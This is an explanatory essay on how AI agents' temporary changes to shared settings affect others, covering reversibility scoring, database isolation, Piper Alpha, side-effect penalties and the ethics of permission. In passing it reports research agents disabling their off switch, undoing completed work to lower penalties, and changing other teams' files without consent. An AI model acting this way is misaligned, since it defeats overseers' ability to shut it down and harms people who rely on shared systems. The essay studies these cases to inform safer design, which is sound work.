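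The definition of the idempotent class has a flaw that matters for settings. The written description covers actions that leave the world unchanged, but the formula requires only that doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once. Switching off a rate limit fits the formula, since doing it again has no further effect, but it does change the world. A designer who applied only the formula would conclude that there was nothing to undo.

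The scheme also leaves out who may undo a change and who saw it. Its example of a reversible pair is creating and deleting a file, but deleting the file destroys anything a colleague has since written in it. The experiments could not reveal such problems because the tools were simulated and came with their classes already assigned.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores the reversibility of actions from 0 to 1 and uses the score to stop actions before they happen. A person first writes down how each tool's effects could be undone. An action can score up to 1 if it has an exact inverse or can be undone while a stated condition holds. If another action can only partly compensate for it, it loses points according to what stays lost, such as a fee. An action scores 0 if it permanently uses something up or sends something outside the system.

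Before the agent changes anything, POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the proposed action, checking the conditions against the current database. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in the undo sequence π

If POLAR finds no complete undo sequence, or the score is below 0.80, it refuses the action. It doesn't test the sequence by running or simulating it.

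Kang and colleagues tried this on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with six small and mid-sized models. The average task score rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. On the shop tasks, five of the six models scored lower, by up to 0.24 points.

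Even the airline gains may have little to do with the score. Kang and colleagues also tested a variant that allowed only actions with an exact inverse. No airline tool has one, so the variant blocked nearly every change. It still raised the tested model's task score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method. Weak agents may do better when something stops them from changing bookings. Task scores also don't measure how much harm the refusals prevented.

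The losses in the shop may have occurred because the actions POLAR blocked most often there were returns and exchanges of delivered goods. POLAR rates these as irreversible, but customers may well have asked for them. Another mode asks the user for confirmation before such an action, but it counts a word such as "ok" in any of the last three messages as consent. Kang and colleagues have no verified results for this mode.

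The opposite error is more likely with temporary changes. All three changes in the running example have an obvious inverse, so a gate like POLAR would probably let them through without a prompt, even though the server team never agreed to have its rate limit switched off. Kang and colleagues state that their score measures recoverability, not whether the user authorised the action.

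## Checking who relies on the old state while the change is in place

Suppose the agent changes the server's rate limit and restores the original value ten minutes later. Any program or person that looked up the limit in between got the changed value. Waghmare and Sufi's third condition for exact restoration is that no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. An agent can check the other two conditions from its own records and permissions, but to check this one it has to find out what other people and programs are doing.

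Database designers have worked on the problem since the 1970s, because many programs read and write the same database at once.

### Transactions and their four guarantees

A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database treats as one unit. The standard example is a bank transfer, which takes money out of one account and adds it to another. If the program finishes, it "commits" and its changes become final. If something goes wrong halfway, the transaction "aborts" and the database rolls its changes back. Haerder and Reuter (1983), in *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery*, gave the four properties of a transaction their usual acronym, ACID:

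- **Atomicity:** either all of the changes take effect or none of them does.
- **Consistency:** a transaction that commits leaves the data in a state that obeys the database's rules.
- **Isolation:** other transactions running at the same time can't see its unfinished work.
- **Durability:** committed changes survive later failures.

A temporary change is like a database transaction that the agent plans from the start to abort. The promise to undo it provides atomicity, since none of the changes will remain. Consistency and durability describe committed results, and here there will be none. But the promise doesn't provide isolation. When an agent saves a shared settings file, everyone who opens the file before the agent restores it gets the changed version.

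*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) explains why undoing a database transaction depends on isolating it from others. If a second transaction reads the first one's output, undoing the first means undoing the second as well, and the second may already have committed. So the database has to hide the first transaction's changes until the first one commits. Gray compares the record that makes undoing possible to the string Theseus unwound in the Labyrinth, which led him back to the entrance but did not reverse his killing of the Minotaur.

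Two early researchers, Bjork and Davies, also considered telling readers about changes. As Haerder and Reuter describe it, data would be marked as subject to change without notice, subject to change with notice, or final. Gray reports that Bjork and Davies also proposed recording which transactions had used which values, so that a correction could reach all of them. The bookkeeping and expected slowness discouraged most people, and a later analysis found that the records would grow exponentially. Databases mostly hide unfinished work from readers instead.

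### A dirty read, step by step

*A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) defines a dirty read as a case where one transaction changes an item and another reads it before the first has committed or rolled back. If the first then rolls back, the second has read a value that "never really existed".

Suppose the agent lowers the rate limit from 100 requests a minute to 5 to reproduce a fault that appears only when the server rejects requests. A colleague's import script has 3,000 records to send, one per request. It uses the limit to estimate how long an import will take and cancels any that would take more than two hours. The lower limit increases the estimate for this import from half an hour to ten hours, so the script would cancel it.

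| Time | Agent | Import script | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12:00 | Notes the old value and writes 5 | | 5 |
| 12:03 | | Reads 5 and estimates ten hours | 5 |
| 12:04 | | Cancels the import and emails the customer | 5 |
| 12:10 | Writes back 100 | | 100 |

At 12:10 the settings file is the same as it was before noon, but the import hasn't run and the customer has received an email about a delay. A colleague who investigates the next day will find a limit of 100 and no apparent reason why the script stopped.

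Relying on an unfinished change can cause harm even if the change is never undone. Berenson and colleagues describe two bank accounts holding $50 each. A transfer takes $40 from the first, leaving $10. Before the transfer adds the money to the second, another transaction reads both balances and gets a total of $60, although the customer has $100. The transfer then finishes normally. They conclude that the rule should forbid every read of unfinished work, whether or not a rollback follows.

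They also describe how two agents could leave the limit wrong even if both restore it faithfully. The first agent notes that the limit is 100 and changes it to 5. The second notes 5, believing it to be the normal value, and sets the limit to 500 for a load test. The first finishes and restores 100, then the second finishes and restores 5. The limit now stays at 5 indefinitely, and each agent can truthfully report that it put back what it found.

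Restoring a value only if nobody has changed it since doesn't help here. The first agent would see 500 and leave it alone, and the second would see its own 500 and write back 5. Databases avoid this with a write lock, which stops anybody else from changing the item until the first transaction ends. Berenson and colleagues note that even the weakest locking systems hold such locks, because recovery would fail without them.

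### The arithmetic of time in place

How likely is it that somebody reads the changed value? If reads come at random, independently of one another and at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of at least one in t hours is

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

If others read a setting six times an hour and an agent changes it for ten minutes, there is on average one read during the change. Each of the 600 seconds in that time has a 1 in 600 chance of a read. The chance that every second passes without one is (599/600)^600, or about 37%, which is very close to e^(−1). The chance of at least one read is therefore about 63%.

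| Time in place | Average number of reads | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 seconds | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1 minute | 0.1 | 10% |
| 4 minutes | 0.4 | 33% |
| 10 minutes | 1 | 63% |
| 30 minutes | 3 | 95% |
| 1 hour | 6 | 99.8% |

Halving the length of a change that lasts a minute or so roughly halves the risk. Halving an hour-long change hardly reduces it, because somebody will almost certainly read the setting anyway. Repetition also raises the risk, so an agent that makes the one-minute change twenty times a day has an 86% chance of exposing at least one reader to it that day.

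Some reads do no damage. If only one read in ten would change what the reader does, the ten-minute change has about a 10% chance of causing a different action. The agent will rarely know either number, but it can often find out which programs read a file and roughly how often.

Some programs read a setting on a schedule rather than at random. If a job reads it every ten minutes, a ten-minute change will overlap with a read, but an agent that knows the schedule can fit a one-minute change between two reads. A service that reads its settings only when it starts is a bigger problem. If it restarts at 12:05, while the change is in place, it picks up the limit of 5 and keeps it until the next restart, which could be weeks after the agent has restored the file.

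Some systems push a new setting to every reader at once. On 5 December 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, a company that carries web traffic for many other sites, switched off an internal testing tool because it could not handle a change they were rolling out. Cloudflare said the tool wasn't needed at the time and had no effect on customers' traffic. But the engineers used a configuration system that reaches all of the company's servers within seconds, and switching the tool off triggered a fault in one version of its proxy software, which passes on web requests. The outage affected about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves, according to TechInformed (2025). It lasted 25 minutes, until Cloudflare reverted the change, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. No agent was involved, and Cloudflare may not have planned to turn the tool back on soon, but a change meant to last one minute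 would also have reached every server.

### Settings shared between agents and people

An agent may not realise that others use a setting it changes. CLI Agent Spec's *Global Configuration State Contamination*, part of a set of design guidelines for command-line tools, describes tools that save an option for the whole machine when the agent wanted it for only one task. In one example, an agent sets a tool's output format to JSON, a format for programs, and the user then gets JSON in every new terminal. In a more dangerous example, the agent switches the tool to a test account, and the user unknowingly runs their next command in that account.

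Agent sessions that share a folder can disrupt each other in a similar way. A Cursor user reported that chat sessions kept changing branch (the line of work they were on) when another session opened a different one. A reply in *Sessions silently switch git branch when another session opens a different branch* explained that all sessions on a folder share a single working copy, so a switch by any agent applies to all of them. In *5 Claude Code Instances in Parallel with git worktree*, kanta13jp1 describes a session that stashed briefly to fetch updates and stashed another session's edits too, which OpenClaw's stash rule is meant to prevent.

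A private copy can solve both problems. Git can create a "worktree", a second folder with its own files and branch that shares the project's history. If each session has its own worktree, edits in one session never touch the files in another, according to Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees*. For settings, CLI Agent Spec recommends that tools save options locally by default and warn when they change a machine-wide file. It also suggests that agents pass an option with a single command instead of saving it.

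The agent in the running example could have avoided all three temporary changes this way. It could have tested the last committed version in a separate worktree without moving the developer's edits, skipped the second test with a command-line option, and started its own copy of the server with its own rate limit. Nobody else would have seen any of this, so the agent would have had much less to ask about.

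A private copy isn't always possible. The fault may appear only on the shared server, or the agent may be unable to copy a large database or an outside company's service. Locking the shared system makes everyone else wait, and agents are slow. Gray was writing about transactions that lasted a second or two, and expected locks to work badly for those that lasted days. For the longer ones, Gray suggested letting others see unfinished changes and designing each undo to preserve any changes they make later.

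Researchers are now adapting these methods to agents. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes releasing a step's effects only after a check passes. *Atomix* (2026) holds some effects back until a task commits, because the usual recovery methods start only after an effect has reached the outside. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) argues that designers should define isolation separately for each kind of resource, stating when other tasks and outside observers can see a change.

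Weaker isolation can still let a reader act on old information. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports on 900 sessions in which several GPT-4o agents shared data. Under snapshot isolation, where each task reads a fixed copy of the committed data, one workload had three failures. In each, one agent wrote a support ticket twice, and a second agent read the first version and passed it on. The system missed this because it checked for conflicts only when a task had written something, and the second agent had written nothing. GPT-4o is an old model, but a better one wouldn't have closed this gap in the checking. When a wasted model call would be costly, the study recommends locking an item before an agent reads it.

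### Piper Alpha

If an agent can't hide a change, the people who rely on the old state need to hear about it. They didn't on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform destroyed by explosions and fire on 6 July 1988. Most of the physical evidence sank, so Lord Cullen's public inquiry could establish only the most likely sequence of events. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005) and Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha* (2018) summarise it.

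Two pumps moved a flammable liquid, mostly propane. One was running, and the standby pump was out of service for a repair. Under a separate permit, workers had also removed the standby pump's relief valve, which releases excess pressure, and covered the opening with a metal plate. They had not fully tightened the plate or tested it for leaks. The valve wasn't ready by the end of the shift, so they left the job for the next day. The supervisor returned the permit without telling the operating staff. At the handover, the outgoing shift mentioned the pump repair but not the valve, and nobody had noted the valve in the logs either.

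At about 21:45 the running pump stopped, and the night shift could not restart it. They knew the standby pump was due for repair, but according to Macleod and Richardson, that work had not begun and the fault was not especially serious, so using the pump was reasonable. The missing valve was one floor up, out of sight. The suspended permit for the valve work was probably in the safety office, where staff filed permits by trade, not location. The operators started the pump, and liquid leaked past the plate and exploded at about 22:00. Of the 226 people on board, 165 died, as did two rescuers.

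The workers had a permit to remove the valve and intended to replace it, and a written record existed, but none of this helped the people who were about to rely on the valve. An agent that gets the owner's consent and records the change in an event log could fail its colleagues in the same way. Macleod and Richardson also point out that no lock prevented the operators from putting the pump back under pressure. A lock would have protected them even though nobody had told them the valve was missing.

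The platform had another supposedly temporary change in place. Staff switched the fire pumps from automatic to manual whenever divers were in the water, so that the intakes could not suck them in. Diving was so common that the pumps stayed on manual most of the time. After the explosion, nobody could get through the smoke to start them. The pumps might not have helped much anyway, since tests in May of that year had found about half the sprinkler heads in the worst-hit module blocked.

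The death toll on Piper Alpha shouldn't be carried over to software, because gas pipelines from other platforms fed the fire and many men died waiting for instructions to evacuate. According to Hansard (1990), the Energy Secretary told Parliament that Cullen had found failures of communication and weak management control behind the disaster, and that the report made 106 recommendations. The case also isn't evidence of how often a missed handover does harm, since handovers on Piper Alpha were known to be poor and most were not followed by an explosion. It is good evidence for telling people when a safeguard they depend on is missing and they can't see its absence. A rate limit on a shared server is a small safeguard of that kind, but a test that an agent skips in its own private copy is not.

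### False beliefs that outlast the change

What happened to the night shift is an example of what Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, call an epistemic side effect, a change in what others know or believe that was not part of the AI system's stated objective. In one of their examples, somebody eats the chocolate cake in the fridge, and your unchanged belief that you can have it after dinner becomes false.

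A temporary change can lead to two kinds of false belief, and restoring the old value corrects one but causes the other. A member of the server team who never looks at the file believes that the limit is 100, which is false from 12:00 to 12:10 and then true again. The person who wrote the import script sees why it cancelled and concludes that the limit is 5. That is true at 12:03 but becomes false at 12:10, when the agent restores the old value.

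Klassen and colleagues tested a way to train a robot to avoid such effects in a simulated kitchen. The robot takes utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, cooks, and leaves. A human then comes in, unable to see inside closed cupboards, and looks for one or the other. On its last step, the robot receives

α₁·r + γ·α₂·E[V(h, s)]

where r is its ordinary reward and V is the total reward the human can expect, given what the human has observed (h) and the actual state of the kitchen (s). E averages over what the human might want, α₁ and α₂ set how much each part counts, and γ is a discount for later rewards.

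With this reward, the robot spent four extra steps putting everything back where it had found it, and the human lost nothing. A robot without it left everything in one cupboard. As a result, a human looking for the dishes lost 7 points, and a human who would check only one cupboard never found them. In another test, a robot without the reward knocked over a "Wet Floor" sign and the human slipped, while the robot with it walked around the sign.

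These were a few small simulations, and the researchers wrote the human behaviour by hand. The simulations also leave out the period that matters most for temporary changes, because the human always arrives after the robot has finished. This reward would not penalise a robot that knocked the sign over and stood it up again before leaving, even though a person crossing the floor in between could have slipped.

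People who rely on the old value need to be told before the change or while it is in place, while people who have read the changed value need to be told once it has been undone. Haerder and Reuter asked how the later notice could reach users who may have "already finished their job and left the terminal". An agent that changes a settings file has the same problem, because the file normally keeps no record of who has read it.

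## What side-effect penalties count, and what they miss

Klassen and colleagues' kitchen robot put the dishes back because its designers had added a term to its reward. They were building on research, mostly from 2017 to 2021, into making reinforcement-learning agents careful in this way. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns to collect as much reward as it can. The designer has to write the reward and will usually leave something out. If a robot is rewarded only for carrying a box across a room quickly, it has no reason to walk around a vase in its path.

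Nobody can list everything that such a robot should leave alone, so researchers looked for a general measure of disturbance that they could subtract from the reward for any task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward for each step as

r − β · d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the agent's action, s′ is a "baseline" state to compare it with, d measures how far s departs from s′, and β sets how much the penalty counts. They prefer a penalty to a ban on irreversible actions because some tasks require them. An agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, and with a penalty the reward for the omelette can outweigh the cost of the eggs. A few seconds saved would not outweigh the cost of the vase.

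### Relative reachability

A simple choice for d is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. But this penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues showed the problem in a small grid world where a box blocks the way to a goal. On the quick route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box sideways and can still move it afterwards. Neither push is fully reversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The penalty was therefore the same for both, and the agent took the quick route.

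Their alternative, relative reachability, looks at every state and not only the baseline. If the quickest route from state x to state y takes N steps, the reachability of y from x is

R(x; y) = γᴺ

where γ is a discount of at most 1. With a discount of 0.9, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9, and a state two steps away has 0.81. If no route exists, the reachability is 0. The penalty is then

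d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

where the sum runs over all states y and |S| is the number of states. This is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each state, compared with the baseline. States that have become easier to reach count as zero and don't offset the losses. Pushing the box into the corner puts many states permanently out of reach, so it costs more than pushing it sideways, and agents with this penalty took the longer route.

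### Three baselines

The penalty also depends on the baseline state. The most obvious baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach the starting state, so it receives a penalty for something it didn't do. Agents trained with relative reachability and this baseline learned to take the sushi off the belt.

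The second baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can lead the agent to undo changes it should keep. In another test, the belt carried a vase that would fall off the end and break, and the agent earned 50 points for lifting it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the intact vase counted as a departure from the baseline at every later step. The agent collected its points and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

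The third baseline is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The penalty then applies to each action once, when the agent takes it, and the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back. This baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, skipping its latest action would no longer save the vase by the time it breaks. The method therefore simulates two futures in which the agent does nothing more, one with the latest action and one without, and compares them. With this addition, relative reachability avoided the bad behaviour in the sushi, vase and box tests.

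### A setting switched off and on again

In the vase experiment, undoing counts as a fault, but an owner usually wants an agent to undo a temporary change. To see how each baseline handles a temporary change, suppose the rate limit is the only thing that can change, it is either on or off, and switching it takes one step. The discount is 0.9.

If the baseline is "on" and the limit is now off, the reachability of "on" has fallen from 1 to 0.9, a loss of 0.1. The reachability of "off" has risen, which counts as zero. The average over the two states is 0.05. The other figures follow in the same way:

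| What the agent does | Penalty against the starting state | Penalty against skipping the latest action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switches the limit off | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Leaves it off for another step | 0.05 | 0 |
| Switches it back on | 0 | 0.05 |

These are the values of d before the designer multiplies them by β. The "never acted" baseline gives the same figures as the starting state because nothing else in this world changes.

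If the penalty compares the current state with the starting state, it grows with each step the change stays in place. Leaving the limit off for ten steps adds up to a penalty of 0.5, and restoring it stops the total from growing. This is roughly what an owner would want, except that the total also stops growing when the task ends. If the agent has one step left, in which it answers the developer's question, restoring the limit first avoids a penalty of only 0.05, even if the limit would otherwise stay off for months.

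Under the third baseline, an agent is penalized again for undoing its change. The penalty is 0.05 for switching the limit off and leaving it off, and 0.10 for switching it off and on again, whether it was off for one step or a thousand. Simulating the future doesn't help, because the simulated agent takes no further action, so an agent that intends to restore the limit gets the same penalty for switching it off as one that doesn't.

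With no discount (γ = 1), every entry in the table is zero, because each state can always be reached from the other. The agent then gets no penalty for the temporary change, but also none for leaving the limit off permanently.

The later paper *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem. An agent has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the third baseline, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so the penalty gives it no reason to go back and close the door.

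They conclude that undoing an effect is desirable when it was only a means to the task, like opening the door, and undesirable when it was the task's goal, like rescuing the vase on the belt. No penalty of this kind can distinguish the two cases by itself. They suggest comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, and writing the task reward so that the agent keeps receiving it while the intended result lasts, for example for every step in which the rescued vase is intact. By their distinction between means and goals, an agent should undo all three changes in the running example, because the developer asked only for an explanation.

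### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with attainable rewards. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions besides the one for its task. The agent doesn't try to earn these rewards, but it pays a penalty if an action changes how much of them it could earn:

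Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could earn under extra reward i if it starts with action a in state s. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing. The agent divides the penalty by the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅) over all the extra rewards, multiplies the result by a weight λ, and subtracts that from its task reward.

In the rate limit example, suppose one extra reward gives 1 for each step the limit is on and another gives 1 for each step it is off. With a discount of 0.9, leaving the limit on forever yields 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, of the first reward. If the agent switches the limit off now, the most it can get of the first reward is 9.1, by switching the limit straight back on. The most it can get of the second reward rises from 8.1 to 9. Each has changed by 0.9, so the penalty is 1.8, or about 0.10 after dividing by the scale of 18.1. Leaving the limit off then adds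 no penalty, because that is the same as doing nothing. Switching it back on incurs the 1.8 penalty again.

So this method also penalizes the agent for cleaning up. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, reaching the goal earned 1 point and λ was 0.67, so each switch would carry a penalty of about 0.07. An agent would accept that penalty to finish its task, but it would have no reason to incur a second one by restoring the limit unless the task reward covered restoration.

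The method penalises gains in ability as well as losses because an agent that expects people to switch it off could keep its abilities by hiding or by disabling the off switch. Compared with doing nothing, that would be a gain, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. In one of five grid-world tests, agents penalised only for losses did disable the switch. The full method passed all five tests with 30 randomly generated extra rewards, and in further trials as few as five were enough.

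One of those tests was the vase on the belt. Turner and colleagues wanted to prevent an agent from undoing its work to lower its penalty, and gave the example of a robot that builds a car and immediately takes it apart. Their penalty also discourages agents from tidying up after themselves, which is unsurprising because they were not trying to encourage that.

### Learning to reset

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained agents to undo their own work. A robot that learns by trial and error needs many attempts at a task, and a person usually has to put everything back between attempts. To reduce this work, their agent learns two policies (rules for choosing actions) at once. The forward policy does the task, and the reset policy returns the world to roughly its starting condition.

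Before the forward policy takes an action, the agent estimates how well the reset policy could recover from it. When the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this estimate is the probability that the reset will work. If the estimate is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over instead. If the reset policy fails several times in a row, the agent calls for a person to reset the world by hand.

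In one simulated task, a robot arm pushes a puck and can knock it out of reach. The new method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training and eventually earned as much reward. In another, a running robot can fall off a cliff, and the method needed about a tenth as many manual resets as ordinary training and earned more reward. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without lengthening the training.

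Of the methods in this section, this one comes closest to an agent that checks whether it can undo a change before saying it will. It has two weaknesses as a model for coding agents. The agent can't recognise a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one, which is acceptable in a simulation but not in a developer's project folder. Its standard for restoration is also too loose for recovering a morning's edits. In the robot experiments, a reset counted as successful if the final state scored more than 0.7 out of 1 for resemblance to the start.

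Research on learning without resets has continued, and *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for it, cites successors to this method from as late as 2025.

### Ownership, agreement and what others know

Like POLAR's score, all of these measures depend on what the agent can return to or still achieve. None of them includes a term for who owns what the agent changes. In the two-state example, the penalty for switching off the rate limit is 0.05 whether the limit belongs to the server team or to the developer who assigned the task.

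Larger worlds have the same problem. Suppose there are ten independent settings and the agent can switch each of them in one step. Under the relative reachability formula, the penalty for switching off any one of them is 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or about 0.03. Switching off the rate limit on a shared server therefore gets the same penalty as switching off the colour scheme in the developer's editor. Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2018 that designers could give some states more weight than others and learn the weights from human feedback. That could increase the penalty for the rate limit, but the penalty for changing an important setting would still be the same whether it belonged to the developer or to somebody else.

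Consent doesn't change the penalty either. If the server team says yes, "on" and "off" are still one step apart, so the agent receives the same penalty for a change the team has approved as for one it has refused. A designer could include permission in the description of the state, but under attainable utility preservation this might backfire. If the team's approval lets the agent edit a file it could not edit before, asking has increased what the agent can do, which the method penalises.

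The penalty is also the same whether or not the agent tells anyone about the change. A temporary change can leave people with false beliefs, but the penalty would count those beliefs only if the states included what people believe. In these experiments, the states included little more than the positions of objects.

The researchers designed their penalties mostly to prevent lasting damage by an agent whose reward was wrong, and they didn't offer them as a theory of consent. A designer who used one to decide when an agent should ask for consent would be going beyond its intended purpose.

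### Future tasks and other agents

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) argue that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. An agent that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it. So they reward the agent for being able to do possible future tasks, each of which is to reach some state of the world. The agent gets full credit for a future task if it could complete the task at least as quickly as a hypothetical agent that had done nothing so far.

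The agent gets this reward in full at the end of the task but only a fraction of it, 1 − γ, at each earlier step. With the rate limit and a discount γ of 0.9, the agent loses 0.005 for each step the limit is off and 0.05 if it is still off at the end. Leaving the limit off at the end loses the agent as much reward as leaving it off for ten earlier steps, or a hundred with the discount of 0.99 used in the exact experiments. This gives the agent a clear reason to restore the limit before it finishes.

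However, the small penalty for each earlier step represents the chance that the current task stops at that moment and a new one begins. It does not account for the chance that someone else's program, such as an import script, reads the setting in the meantime, because the penalty considers only the agent's own future tasks.

In grid-world tests, an exact version of this method caused no side effects wherever it could run, but ran out of memory on the largest puzzle. A version that used a neural network to estimate the values could handle that puzzle and caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent without the method.

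Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, brought other agents into the reward. They argue that earlier methods consider only how an action affects the agent's own abilities, whereas what matters is how it affects everyone else. Most of their formulas, like the later one for the kitchen robot, add a term when the agent finishes, based on how well others can expect to do from then on. One formula applies at every step while the others are also at work:

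α₁ · r₁ + Σ αᵢ · E[rᵢ]

Here r₁ is the agent's own reward, E[rᵢ] is agent i's expected reward in that step, and the weights α set how much each agent counts. The paper explains the need for this formula with the example of a worker who takes a tool from the shed and carries it around for a whole shift, long after finishing with it. The worker eventually returns the tool, but nobody else can use it until then. Of the measures in this section, only this formula counts the harm a temporary change does to other people while it is in place.

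They tested it in a simulated workshop where two agents each need to make a box and there is only one key to the factory. Every step costs a point. The first agent's weight on its own reward was 1, and they varied its weight on the other agent's:

| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's total | Second agent's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
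| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key takes 1 point from the first agent and saves the second agent 90, so even a very small weight is enough. Many temporary changes by coding agents are probably similar. Restoring a rate limit takes one command, but a colleague can lose a day if the agent forgets.

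Another of their examples comes close to representing ownership. One agent has a garden on the shortest path to an exit and loses 20 points if anybody walks through it. A second agent walks through if it gives the gardener no weight. With a weight of 1 it goes around, and with a weight of 10 it also spends 50 points on a fence to keep a third agent out. But it never asks for permission, and only the gardener's displeasure protects the garden. If the gardener didn't mind, or if crossing saved enough steps, the agent would walk through.

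The method also needs information that an agent at work rarely has. A coding agent that doesn't know the import script exists can't give it any weight. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume that the agent knows roughly what others want and how they behave. They suggest that this knowledge could come from watching the environment, simulation or crowdsourcing, but they did not try to work out how to get realistic estimates. They also point out that different agents' rewards may not be on the same scale.

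### Use with language-model agents

Very little of this mathematics has reached agents built on language models. Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues (2018) considered impractical beyond grid worlds. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) reviewed the field and found promising results for some kinds of side effect but important unsolved problems. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) still described such measures as limited to fairly simple environments, because they require the agent to observe the state of the world. An agent with a command line doesn't meet that requirement, since it can't observe most of what its commands affect.

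Attainable utility preservation has worked beyond grid worlds, in a more complicated simulated environment called SafeLife, according to Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues. But *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), the study that tried it there, warns developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty from attainable utility preservation, replacing the original calculations with scores that language models give to a coding agent's proposed changes.

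Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, studied language-model agents that changed files as favours to one another, sometimes breaking an absent team's software. When the researchers penalised favours that harmed the absent team, the harmful share fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, and the share of tasks in which agents did favours fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. This is fairly good evidence that a penalty for harm to others can influence such agents. But the researchers tested for harm only in the files as the agents left them, so a change that broke the absent team's software for ten minutes and was then undone would not have counted.

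Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, cite the work on side effects, but instead of using a penalty, they label each tool by its effect and give each label a rule. Before a destructive action, such as deleting data or sending an email, the agent must propose it and wait for the user to confirm. Before a change that someone can correct later, it only has to read the current state. They trained small open models on examples that followed these rules, and the habit of confirming carried over only partly to tools the models had not seen. Under these rules, an agent would have to look up the old value before turning off the server team's rate limit, but it would not have to ask.

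## Whether an interference that leaves no trace still needs permission

Suppose an agent switches off the server team's rate limit without asking and restores it a few minutes later. Nothing goes wrong, and the team may never find out. Legal philosophers have argued for about twenty years over whether an act like this can wrong anyone, usually using the example of someone who takes a nap in a stranger's home without permission and leaves no trace.

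### A nap in somebody else's bed

In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who enters your home while you are out, naps in your bed and leaves. Nobody ever learns of it, and nothing in the house is different afterwards.

Ripstein was writing about the limits of criminal law. John Stuart Mill's "harm principle" allows society to use force against people only to prevent harm to others. Ripstein thinks most liberals would want the law to forbid the nap even though it harms nobody, so he proposes a "sovereignty principle" instead, based on Mill's own remark that individuals are sovereign over their bodies and minds. Ripstein (2011), in *Civil Recourse and Separation of Wrongs and Remedies*, sets out the reasoning for property:

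1. To pursue any purpose, people need means, which are their own bodies and abilities and the things they own.
2. A thing is yours if you alone, as against other private people, may decide what purposes it serves.
3. Someone who uses it without your permission makes that decision for you.
4. That person therefore wrongs you, "even if you suffer no measurable loss".

On this view, the owner's right applies in full, however little the owner would lose and however good the other person's purpose. An honest mistake about who owns the thing doesn't excuse that person either.

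In *Authority and Coercion*, Ripstein gives the example of slaves with kind masters. They may have plenty of options, but they are still unfree because they have each option only as long as the master allows it. By the same reasoning, if anyone could borrow your things without asking whenever they meant to put them back, you would have those things only when nobody else wanted them.

Undoing a change doesn't remove the need for permission. In *As if it had never happened* (2007), Ripstein argues that a remedy gives owners back what they have a right to, but serves "to repair the damage, not to license it". An agent that restores the rate limit has done what it should, but that does not mean it was entitled to switch the limit off.

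### Replies from harm and risk

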